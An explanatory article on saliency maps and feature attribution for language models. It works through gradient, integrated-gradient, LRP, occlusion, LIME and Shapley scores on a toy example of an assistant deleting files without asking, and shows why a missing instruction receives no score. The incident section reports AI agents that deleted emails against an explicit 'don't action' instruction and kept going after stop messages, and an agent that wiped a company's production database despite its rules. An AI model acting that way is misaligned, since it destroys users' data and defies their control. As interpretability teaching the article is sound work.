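# Saliency maps and feature attribution: what they can and cannot explain about a model's error on one input

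## What is a saliency map, and why use one to explain an error?

A saliency map uses brightness or colour to show scores for the parts of one input to a machine-learning model, such as pixels or words. Each score estimates how much that part contributed to the model's output. Methods that produce such scores are called feature attribution methods. One of the most common reasons to use a saliency map is to explain an error. When a classifier mislabels a photograph, or an assistant does something its user did not want, a map of that input is often a good place to look for the cause. But some errors happen because the input lacks something, and a map only has scores for what the input contains.

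### Tokens, embeddings, logits and gradients

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the example "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens, two of them for "Krusty". The model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next, and "No" is the most likely at about 36 per cent. The chosen token is added to the text and the model repeats the computation, so a long answer takes many predictions. Anyone making a saliency map has to choose which of them to explain.

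Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. The model's layers transform these numbers and produce a logit, or raw score, for each possible next token. A last step converts all the logits together into probabilities. The difference matters for explanation because a token's probability can rise when its own logit stays the same and the logits of other tokens fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used raw class scores for this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated pictures of what an image classifier had learned.

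Many attribution methods start from the gradient of a logit, which measures how fast, and in which direction, the logit changes when each number in the input changes slightly. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (2014) explains that a large gradient marks the words that need the least change to affect the score the most. Since a word itself can't change slightly, gradient methods consider small changes to its embedding and give one score for every number in it. A further rule then combines these into a single score per word, a step that *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) describes.

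### What a map looks like

For a photograph, the map of Simonyan and colleagues is a second image of the same size, bright where a small change to a pixel would move the class score most and dark elsewhere. The bright patch tends to sit on the object, so they used the maps in a public contest for locating objects. Because a map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, they used it as a starting point. They sampled the photograph's colours where the map was brightest and where it was darkest, had a segmentation program use those samples to separate object from background, and drew a box around the largest connected piece of object. With five guesses per image, the boxes failed on 46.4 per cent of the test set, against 29.9 per cent for the winner. That is respectable for a network trained only on labels naming the objects, without any marks showing where they were.

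For a prompt, the map is the text with its words coloured. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool that lets a user click on part of a model's output and see the preceding text shaded, darker where it had more influence. The user can view scores by token, word, sentence or paragraph, which helps when a prompt is several pages long.

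Some maps use two colours, because a word can count against an output as well as for it. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that asks for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style and adds, "You are not allowed to use any commas in your response." A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, began with "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would have followed the rule. On the map, red words favoured the comma and blue words favoured "and". The word "commas" is clearly blue on the map for a larger model of the same family but not on the small model's map, which suggests that the ban had too little effect on the small model's output.

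The technique came to language models from image classifiers. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using gradients to explain single predictions, with examples from flowers, handwritten digits and drug candidates. Simonyan and colleagues then applied gradients to a deep network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and showed that one backward pass was enough to produce a map. Within a year, *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents* applied the method to text, ranking a document's sentences by score to build a summary, and *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014) used it to extract the sentences in film reviews that bear on the verdict. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, drew maps over word embeddings, and for "I hate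 the movie", "hate" scored high in all three of their networks. Their longer sentence, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", exposed a weakness. The simplest network correctly classed it as very negative, but its map emphasised only the second clause. Researchers have since gone from explaining the label of one sentence to explaining the next token in generated text, and the inputs have grown longer, with one set of prompts in the study by Tan and colleagues averaging more than 12,000 tokens.

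### One output, or the model in general

A saliency map addresses why a model gave a particular output for one input, called the target input. The answer can differ from what the model relies on in general.

Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to separate one species of iris, *Iris versicolor*, from two others, using four measurements of each flower. Petal size mattered most overall, but the classifier set an *Iris setosa* apart from *versicolor* because its petals were smaller, and an *Iris virginica* because its petals were larger. A general ranking of the four measurements would put petal size at the top but would not show this difference.

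Simonyan and colleagues separated the two questions in the same way, using one technique for each. The first generates an artificial image that scores highly for a class, such as dogs, to show what the network has learned about that class without reference to any photograph. The second, the saliency map, applies to one photograph and one class, so a single map cannot support a general claim. If the word "delete" is dark on the map of one prompt, that is evidence about one output. We would have to test other prompts to find out whether the model treats "delete" the same way in them.

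### What an explanation of an error is for

Knowing that a model failed is not enough to know what to change. Tan and colleagues point out that the same wrong behaviour can come from too little weight on a relevant word, too much weight on an irrelevant one, or a bias in the model's internal representations. Each of these causes needs a different repair.

The easiest repair is to edit the prompt. Tenney and colleagues describe a developer whose model recommends dishes from a menu, using a prompt with a few worked examples. For a user who likes cheese and cannot eat eggs, the model correctly says that a quiche contains eggs, then calls it worth trying. The developer opens a sentence-level saliency map of the recommendation. One of the darkest sentences is from a worked example about onion soup for someone who dislikes onions. The next line reads "You have to try it", which is probably a copying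 mistake. The developer corrects the example and runs the test again. This is an illustration by the people who built the tool, not a measured result, but it shows how people hope to use a saliency map. The developer still had to find the mistake, because the dark sentence was accurate and the error was in the line after it.

Other errors need a change to the model. In one procedure from *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), people study the explanations of a model with a known bug and either suggest input features to remove or mark where the explanations are wrong. Engineers then retrain the model using this feedback. The explanations count as useful if the model's performance on test data improves.

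People can also use an explanation to predict the next failure. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier on pictures in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the background, and it reached 97 per cent accuracy on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them. The attribution methods they tried placed weight on the background. Someone who saw this on a few maps could reasonably predict that the network would label a bird in front of bamboo as a dog. This is the most demanding of the three uses, because the prediction holds only if the map shows what actually drove the output.

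### The assistant that deletes without asking

One example will serve throughout. A user gives an assistant with access to a server this prompt:

> You maintain this server. The disk is almost full. Delete the old log files in the archive folder.

The assistant deletes the files. The user had expected to see a list and be asked for approval first, and some of the files turn out to matter. The prompt lacks the line "Ask before deleting." If that line would have made the assistant stop and ask, it is a missing cue, which is something absent from the target input whose addition would have prevented the error.

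Suppose the user now wants a map, and picks the first token of the delete command as the output to explain. Nobody has computed this map, but "Delete" would plausibly be the darkest word. "Log files" and "archive folder" might come next, since they determine what the command acts on, followed by "old" and, more faintly, "The disk is almost full". "You maintain this server" and the small words would probably stay nearly white. All of these colours could be accurate, since the word "Delete" did lead to a deletion. But the user doesn't object to that word, because deleting old logs was the task, and the map can't colour the line that would have helped, because that line wasn't in the prompt.

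Something close to this happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta who had connected OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to her email. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted or archived hundreds of messages. Yue said that her large inbox had triggered compaction and that her instruction got lost in the process. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes compaction as compressing or summarising a long session once it fills the model's context window. If she is right, the cue she had written was missing from the model's input when it acted on her emails.

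This case is less clear than the one with the log files. Yue also sent messages telling the agent to stop, and it carried on, so a lost instruction cannot fully explain its behavior. The agent later wrote that it did remember her rule and had violated it, but this is weak evidence about the cause because Yue had just repeated the rule in the message it was answering.

A second incident that spring looks similar and has a different structure. On 24 April the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, with a single call to its cloud provider, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports. Here rules did exist. The founder, whom HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* quotes, said that the rules the agent afterwards recited matched both Cursor's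 system prompt and the company's own project rules. If so, a map of that input would have had warnings to score, and one could ask why they had so little effect. (One could also ask how well they fitted. The rule in the quotation forbids destructive git commands, and this was a call to a cloud service.)

### Where the cause can lie

If the prompt in the log files example had also contained the sentence "Finish without interrupting me", left over from an earlier task, the cause of the error would be in the words present. A map could colour that sentence, and the user could remove it, much as the developer did with the onion soup.

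In this account, a missing cue causes the error. The remedy is to add words to the prompt, but a map can score only words that are already there. In Tenney and colleagues' example, the developer then added two principles to the menu prompt, one of which asked for clear statements about suitability for people with dietary restrictions. The recommendation now read "Not suitable for you", and the new map strongly shaded that principle, which a map of the old prompt could not have included.

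The cause can also lie outside the input, in the training data or in the model's weights, the numbers set by training. An assistant whose training rewarded finishing tasks at once might delete first under almost any wording. Tenney and colleagues describe what looks like such a failure. A model set up a school arithmetic problem with the right numbers but got the sum wrong. After the developer removed some distracting annotations from the prompt, the map focused more on the relevant numbers, but the answer was still wrong. The developer concluded that the model was poor at arithmetic and might need a calculator.

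Researchers have separate tools for these places, though their categories do not match this division exactly. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish attribution to the features of an input, to the examples in the training data, and to components inside the model such as single neurons. None of these categories covers a word that nobody wrote. Adebayo and colleagues sort bugs by whether the defect is in the training data, the model's parameters or the input at the time of use. An instruction lost in compaction would fit the last category, because compaction altered the input before it reached the model. A line that the user never thought of fits less well, because the input arrived exactly as written.

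The same error can sometimes be prevented in more than one place. A model trained to confirm every deletion would have asked about the log files when given the same prompt, so the user who adds a line to the prompt and the developer who retrains the model may both be right about how to prevent the error. Only the user's fix changes the input, and the map doesn't include the words to add because they weren't in the original prompt.

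## How are the scores computed?

Suppose the user had ended the prompt about the log files with "Ask before deleting." A map of this longer prompt would include the line, and its colour should show that it counts against deleting at once. Attribution methods arrive at such a score in different ways, and a toy model that we can work out by hand makes them easier to compare. Let a stand for "Delete", b for "The disk is almost full" and c for "Ask before deleting", each with the value 1 if the phrase is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. The model computes an error score:

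> E = 2a + b − 4c

The assistant deletes without asking when E is above 0. With all three phrases in the prompt, E = 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, so the assistant asks first. Because E is a sum, there is little room for dispute that the phrases contribute 2, 1 and −4. Methods that agree here can disagree when words interact, as words do in any real language model.

### Gradients

E changes by 2 for each unit of a, by 1 for each unit of b and by −4 for each unit of c, so these three numbers are its gradient. The plain gradient method uses their sizes and drops the signs:

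> score of feature i = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Here f is the output, xᵢ is the value of feature i, and ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which f changes with xᵢ. The scores are 2, 1 and 4. "Ask before deleting" would be the darkest phrase on the map, but the map would not show that it works against the error.

Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies by the value of the feature:

> score of feature i = xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ

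Every value in the example is 1, so the scores are 2, 1 and −4. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares multiplying gradient by value to the way people check a linear model, where they multiply each coefficient by its feature's value. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, while the product estimates how much the feature contributed at its current value.

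With a real prompt, each token's gradient is a list of numbers as long as the token's embedding. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) describes two ways to reduce this list to a single score. The first adds up the absolute values of the numbers in the gradient, which gives its L1 norm. The second multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products. This dot product is the text version of gradient times input.

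Suppose a token has the embedding (0.5, −1, 2) and the gradient (2, 1, −0.5). The gradient's L1 norm is 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, and its dot product with the embedding is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The output is quite sensitive to changes in this token, but the token itself counts mildly against the output. Yin and Neubig left norms out of a study in which people had to predict a model's choice between two words, because a norm can't show whether a token counts for or against the output.

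Both kinds of score take little compute. The model runs once from input to output (a forward pass), then one computation in the opposite direction (a backward pass) gives the gradient for every token at once.

### When the gradient is zero

Gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

> f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

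ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1. When x is greater than 1, 1 − x is negative, so the ReLU gives 0 and f stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore 0, and gradient times input gives x a score of 2 × 0 = 0, even though x is the only input and setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

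This is usually called gradient saturation, and it could easily affect a prompt. If any one of three sentences would be enough to make the assistant act immediately, then slightly weakening one of them changes nothing. The gradient could be close to zero for all three, and a reader of the map would conclude that none of them mattered.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. Their method measures the gradient at many points between the input and a baseline, a reference input such as a black image. With x as the input and x′ as the baseline, the formula is:

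> IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the factor in front is the distance that feature i moves. For the function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1/2 × 2 = 1.

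This equals f(2) − f(0), and a match of this kind holds in general. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores always add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline:

> IG₁ + IG₂ + … + IGₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness. For the toy model with a baseline of zeros, the gradient is the same at every point on the line, so the scores are again 2, 1 and −4. They add up to −1, which is E with all three phrases present minus E with none.

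Completeness lets people treat the scores as shares of a total. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, Sundararajan and colleagues found that bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46 per cent of one molecule's score and all other pairs for −3 per cent. For text, the formula scores every number in an embedding, and adding up the scores for each token preserves the total. They applied this method to a model that classifies questions by the type of answer they need. The words "how many" scored high for a numeric answer, as expected. But in a question about whether Charles Oakley played more minutes than Robert Parish, "charles" scored high for a yes/no answer, which suggested an accidental pattern in the training data.

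A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, and they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. If the scores don't add up to the difference that completeness requires, there are too few points.

The baseline is harder to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. For text they use an embedding of all zeros. No word has that embedding, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, lists padding tokens, average embeddings and random text as alternatives, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically. Embeddings partway along the line from the baseline to the input may not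 correspond to any word either. The page also describes a variant that follows a curved path to stay closer to the embeddings of real words.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey and taxonomy of these methods, uses the function f = x₁ × x₂ and the input (1, 1) to show how the baseline affects the scores. We can think of x₁ as "Delete" and x₂ as "archive folder", in a model that deletes only when it has both a command and a target. From the baseline (0, 0), which represents an empty prompt, each feature scores 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), which represents a prompt that already contains the command, x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1. Both results are valid, but a user who sees only the coloured words can't tell which baseline produced them.

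Sundararajan and colleagues defended the choice of a straight line by arguing that, among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values. Others later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports. That paper gives four sets of properties, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Such proofs make the method less arbitrary, but they don't determine which baseline to use, and a user may care about other properties.

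### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's part among the neurons below that, until it reaches the input. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it for image classifiers. They called the amounts relevance and required the total to stay the same in every layer. If neuron k has relevance Rₖ, a neuron i that feeds into it receives a part in proportion to its contribution:

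> part for neuron i = Rₖ × zᵢₖ / (sum of all contributions to k)

The contribution zᵢₖ is the activation of neuron i multiplied by the weight of its connection to k.

Suppose an output of 3 comes from two neurons, which contributed 4 and −1. These contributions are the neurons' relevance. The first neuron received 6 from the first word and 2 from the second, so it passes 4 × 6/8 = 3 back to the first word and 4 × 2/8 = 1 back to the second. The second neuron received input only from the second word, so it passes all of its −1 back to that word. The first word ends up with 3 and the second with 1 − 1 = 0, and the total is still 3. The second word scores 0 because its two shares cancel, even though it affected both neurons.

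The sum of the contributions can come close to zero, so programs add a small number, ε, to keep the division stable. Sarpong and Commey note that in networks made of ReLUs without constant terms, this version of LRP gives the same scores as gradient times input. The scores also match in the small example above and for E, where they are 2, 1 and −4. *What is relevant in a text document?* extends the method to text classifiers, with a separate set of scores for each class the model could have chosen.

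Transformers, the networks behind current language models, need further rules. Their attention layers compute a weight for each preceding token and multiply it by a list of numbers that represents the token's content. The proportional rule divides a sum, so it doesn't specify how to divide a product. It is also difficult to apply to softmax, the function that turns raw scores into attention weights, and to the normalisation steps that keep activations in a steady range.

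Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive a rule for each of these operations. Where the model multiplies an attention weight by a token's content, each factor gets half the relevance. Normalisation passes relevance on unchanged, because the more obvious approach, a linear approximation at the actual input, would let a constant term absorb about 99 per cent of it. For softmax, the relevance of input i becomes:

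> xᵢ × (Rᵢ − sᵢ × ΣRⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the raw score, sᵢ is the resulting attention weight, and ΣRⱼ is the total relevance that reaches the softmax. Softmax gives every token an equal weight even if all the raw scores are 0. Achtibat and colleagues treat this as a hidden constant that takes some of the relevance, so the scores of the words alone may not add up exactly to the logit.

AttnLRP sends relevance through the whole network, including the feed-forward layers between the attention layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that some early versions of LRP for transformers skipped the feed-forward layers. Despite its extra rules, AttnLRP is close to gradient times input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute.

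Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Two assistants that responded identically to every possible prompt could then have different maps. This is a defect if the user wants to know how the assistant's behaviour depends on the words in the prompt. It matters less if the user wants to trace how one particular network reached its output.

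### Removing words

Occlusion avoids gradients altogether. It removes one word at a time, runs the model again and records the difference:

> score of feature i = f(x) − f(x without i)

For the toy model, removing a lowers E from −1 to −3, so a's score is 2. The scores for b and c are 1 and −4. There are several ways to remove a word from a real prompt. Yin and Neubig set the word's embedding to zero, while others delete the word or replace it with a mask token. The resulting prompt may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

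Occlusion scores can mislead when words depend on each other. Suppose the instruction "Finish without interrupting me" appears twice in a prompt, and either copy is enough to make the assistant delete at once. Removing one copy changes nothing, so both score 0. When two phrases cause the output only together, the scores are too high instead. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives an example where the output is 1 with both features and 0 otherwise. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the scores add up to 2, twice the output they should explain.

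LIME removes words in many random combinations. It runs the model on each shortened prompt and then fits a simple formula to the results:

> g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Each zᵢ is 1 if word i stayed in and 0 if it didn't, and the fitted coefficient φᵢ is the word's score. The fit gives more weight to shortened prompts that are closer to the original. E is already a sum of this form, so the fit recovers 2, 1 and −4 exactly. For a language model the formula is an approximation, and a different random sample can produce different scores.

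Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The idea is to add the words to an empty prompt one by one, record how much the output changes when word i arrives, and average this change over every possible order. If v(S) is the output when only the words in the set S are present, and d is the number of words, the formula is:

> φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

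The sum runs over every set S that leaves out word i, and |S| is the number of words in the set. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. In the toy model, a adds 2 to E in every order, b adds 1 and c adds −4, so the averages are 2, 1 and −4.

Shapley values handle both of the cases where occlusion fails. With two copies of an instruction, the copy added first changes the output and the other adds nothing. Each copy comes first in half the orders, so each scores 1/2. With two phrases that work only together, the phrase added second changes the output, so each again scores 1/2. The scores are complete, meaning they always add up to the output with all the words minus the output with none.

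Two methods can both satisfy completeness and still give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients and Shapley values on the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients give x₁ the whole score of 1, because x₁ is always the smaller number along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each number 1/2. The researchers remark that preferring one answer to the other seems somewhat subjective.

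In 2017 Lundberg and Lee brought Shapley values and several other methods into one framework, SHAP. Its main theorem, as Sarpong and Commey restate it, covers scores that add up as in LIME's formula. Once the output for each subset of features is fixed, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the scores account for the whole output, a feature at its baseline value scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when its contribution grows or stays the same in every combination. The theorem doesn't specify how to compute the output when a feature is absent. One can use a fixed reference value, average over values from other data, or average only over values that fit the features still present, and these methods can give different scores.

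KernelSHAP, a general-purpose procedure, fits the same formula as LIME but weights the combinations of words so that the coefficients equal the Shapley values. Combinations that keep nearly all of the words or almost none get the most weight. Trying every combination would give the exact values, but in practice KernelSHAP uses a sample.

Language models complicate the computation because their answers vary from run to run. Naudot and colleagues explain that the Shapley formula uses the output for the same set of words several times, sometimes adding it and sometimes subtracting it. If the output differs each time, these terms no longer cancel, and completeness fails. They restore completeness by storing the output for each set and reusing it. The totals are then correct, but they still depend on whichever answers the model happened to produce. Their baseline is an empty prompt. The model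 still answers an empty prompt, so they subtract the value of that answer instead of assuming it is zero.

### Explaining one output instead of another

Every method so far needs a number to explain. For a language model, a natural choice is the logit of the token it produced, though many factors affect that logit at once. Yin and Neubig use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early language model, continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" and "walking" would also fit.

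They therefore explain the difference between two logits, that of the token the model produced (the target) and that of an alternative (the foil). This is contrastive attribution. For gradient times input, the formula becomes:

> score of token i = xᵢ · ∇ᵢ(target logit − foil logit)

Here xᵢ is the token's embedding, ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to that embedding, and the dot is the dot product. The token "dog" raises "barking" over the foil "crying", while "stop" raises it over the foil "walking".

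To explain an error, we take the wrong token as the target and the right one as the foil. In the log files example, the target would be the first token of the delete command and the foil the first token of a question to the user. E can serve as the difference between the two. Suppose the logits are:

> deleting = 5a + 2b − c
>
> asking = 3a + b + 3c

With all three phrases present, the logit for deleting is 6 and the logit for asking is 7, so the assistant asks. Subtracting the asking formula from the deleting formula gives E = 2a + b − 4c. A map of the deleting logit alone would have scores of 5, 2 and −1, and "Ask before deleting" would be the faintest phrase. The contrastive map has scores of 2, 1 and −4, so that phrase is the strongest. "Delete" falls from 5 to 2 because it raises both logits, which makes sense if the assistant has to understand the task to ask about it.

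Subtracting the logits also keeps the rest of the vocabulary from affecting the comparison, because the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. But someone has to supply the foil, and a user who wanted the model to ask about the files will get a different map from one who wanted it to refuse.

Yin and Neubig tested the approach on pairs such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself", where "teenagers" should grammatically decide the choice. Contrastive scores generally identified the deciding word better than ordinary scores did. They did so consistently when GPT-2 chose correctly, but when it preferred the ungrammatical word, neither kind of score was clearly better. This is a reason for caution when explaining errors, but the result is hard to interpret, because a model that wrote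 "herself" may have made little use of "teenagers", in which case an accurate map shouldn't highlight it.

### Which question, and at what cost

Sarpong and Commey organise the methods by five choices, each posed as a question. For Shapley values, the main choice is how to define an absent feature. Integrated gradients require a reference ("Compared to what?") and a path from it to the input. LIME and occlusion depend on which altered inputs count as close to the original, and LRP depends on what quantity is passed back through the network. The table applies this scheme to a prompt of n words or tokens and a single output token.

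| Method | Question the scores answer | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | How much would a slight change to this word move the output? | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | What does the word contribute, if the gradient at this input holds all the way to zero? | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the change from the baseline to this input is due to the word, along a straight line? | usually 20 to 300 forward and backward |
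| LRP and AttnLRP | How much of the output reaches the word when a fixed rule divides it layer by layer? | 1 forward (2 when saving memory), 1 backward |
| Occlusion | What changes if this word alone is gone? | n + 1 forward |
| LIME | What weight does the word have in a simple formula that imitates the model near this prompt? | 1 forward per sampled combination |
| Shapley values | What does the word add on average, over all orders of adding words? | 2ⁿ forward if exact, otherwise 1 per sampled combination |

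Prompt length makes the biggest difference to the amount of computation needed. For a 12,000-token prompt, like the long ones in the study by Tan and colleagues, occlusion would need about 12,000 runs to explain one output token, while AttnLRP would need two or three passes. Achtibat and colleagues tested KernelSHAP only on image models because it required too much computation on larger language models. Even the log files prompt, with "Ask before deleting" added, has 21 words and therefore more than two million combinations. It has only four sentences, so scoring whole sentences reduces the number of combinations to 16. Naudot and colleagues also try a sliding window, which forms combinations only among neighbouring features and leaves the others in place, but the scores then no longer satisfy completeness.

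Researchers still use most of these methods on language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on Llama and Mistral models. It also tests DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those on a reference input, and value zeroing, a compute-heavy relative of occlusion that blanks out tokens inside the model. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention weights. Using attention weights alone as scores would take no computation beyond the forward pass, but Achtibat and colleagues point out that the weights aren't specific to any one output, so the same weights would have to explain both deleting and asking.

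Software has made the more complex methods easier to run. Bau Lab teaches with Inseq, a library that offers gradient methods, occlusion and LIME for models such as GPT-2 and Llama. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers* documents code for AttnLRP on Llama and other models. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which is intended to apply LRP to any architecture. It uses the record of operations that standard software keeps for computing gradients.

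Gradients and LRP require access to the model's weights. Someone who uses a commercial assistant over the internet usually has only its text output, so they can use only the removal methods. Naudot and colleagues show how these can work without logits. They compare the answer to each shortened prompt with the answer to the full prompt and use the similarity as the output to explain. The scores then apply to the whole answer, so the user doesn't have to choose a token. In the log files example, though, an answer that lists the files and deletes them might look much like one that lists them and waits for approval, so a general measure of similarity could miss the one difference the user cares about.

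## Why does a missing cue get no score?

The original prompt about the log files has 18 words, so a word-level map of it has 18 scores. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input with d features and returns d scores, one per feature. The three words "Ask before deleting" aren't in the original prompt, so none of the scores can belong to them, whatever formula the method uses. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about image classifiers, noting that attribution methods by construction highlight only features that are present in the input.

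Miglani and colleagues asked a language model whether the film review "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" was positive or negative, and put four worked examples in the prompt. They computed a Shapley value for each example, using the prompt without examples as the baseline. All four lowered the model's confidence in "Positive". The one that lowered it most was "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", which the prompt labelled as positive. A developer could use these scores to decide which example to remove. But if the prompt needed a fifth example, the developer couldn't tell from the scores what it should be.

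### Inputs with an empty slot

Some inputs have a fixed set of slots. A black pixel is still a pixel, and a row in a table has an entry in every column, even if the entry is 0. Suppose the assistant received each request as a row with three columns, one for each phrase in the toy model. "Ask before deleting" would then have a slot, c, even when the user left it out. For the original request, c = 0 and the error score is:

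> E = 2 × 1 + 1 − 4 × 0 = 3

Since E is above 0, the assistant deletes without asking. An attribution method can now score the missing line, but the usual rules set that score to 0. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the feature's value and its baseline, which is 0 − 0. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, which is also 0. Occlusion sets c to 0, which is already its value, so E doesn't change. All three methods give scores of 2, 1 and 0.

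Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) show why so many methods give a missing cue no score in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. They write gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion in a common form, where each score is some version of the gradient multiplied by the feature's value or its distance from the baseline. If the value and the baseline are both 0, the score is 0, however strongly the model would have reacted to the feature if it had been present.

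A map that multiplies by pixel values can hide things that are clearly in the picture. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black is encoded as 0, the map will never highlight the ball.

SHAP turns the zero into an explicit requirement, one of the three conditions in its theorem. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call it missingness:

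> if x′ᵢ = 0, then φᵢ = 0

Here x′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is missing, and φᵢ is its score. They note that LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT already obeyed this rule, and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports the same of every earlier method its authors knew of for explaining single predictions. In LIME for word counts, for example, switching a word on gives it its original count, and switching it off sets its count to 0. A word that isn't in the text has a count of 0 either way, so the switch does nothing.

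Lundberg and Lee need missingness for their theorem to yield a unique set of scores. Their scores add up as in LIME's formula, with each φᵢ multiplied by x′ᵢ, so if x′ᵢ is 0, φᵢ drops out of the sum and could be −4 or 1,000 without changing the total. Missingness fixes it at 0. The zero is therefore a convention, and it isn't evidence that the model would ignore the feature.

### How the words present come to explain the whole error

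Completeness makes the zero more misleading. It requires the scores to add up to 3, the error score of the request minus that of an empty one. "Delete" gets 2 and "The disk is almost full" gets 1. The user objects to neither, but together they account for the entire error, leaving no remainder that might suggest a missing line.

The method compares the request with an empty baseline. "Ask before deleting" is missing from both, so its absence can't contribute to the difference between them.

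Contrastive attribution has the same problem. In the previous section's example, the logit is 7 for deleting and 4 for asking, and the difference of 3 again splits into 2 and 1. Choosing asking as the foil specifies the behaviour the user wanted, but not the words that would have produced it.

A missing line can still affect the scores of other words. Suppose that "Ask before deleting" matters only if there is also a command to delete something:

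> E = 2a + b − 4ac

With all three phrases present, the Shapley values are 0, 1 and −2. Without the line, "Delete" scores 2 and "The disk is almost full" scores 1. Removing the line therefore raises the score of "Delete" from 0 to 2. But the user has only the second map, which doesn't show that this score depends on the line being absent.

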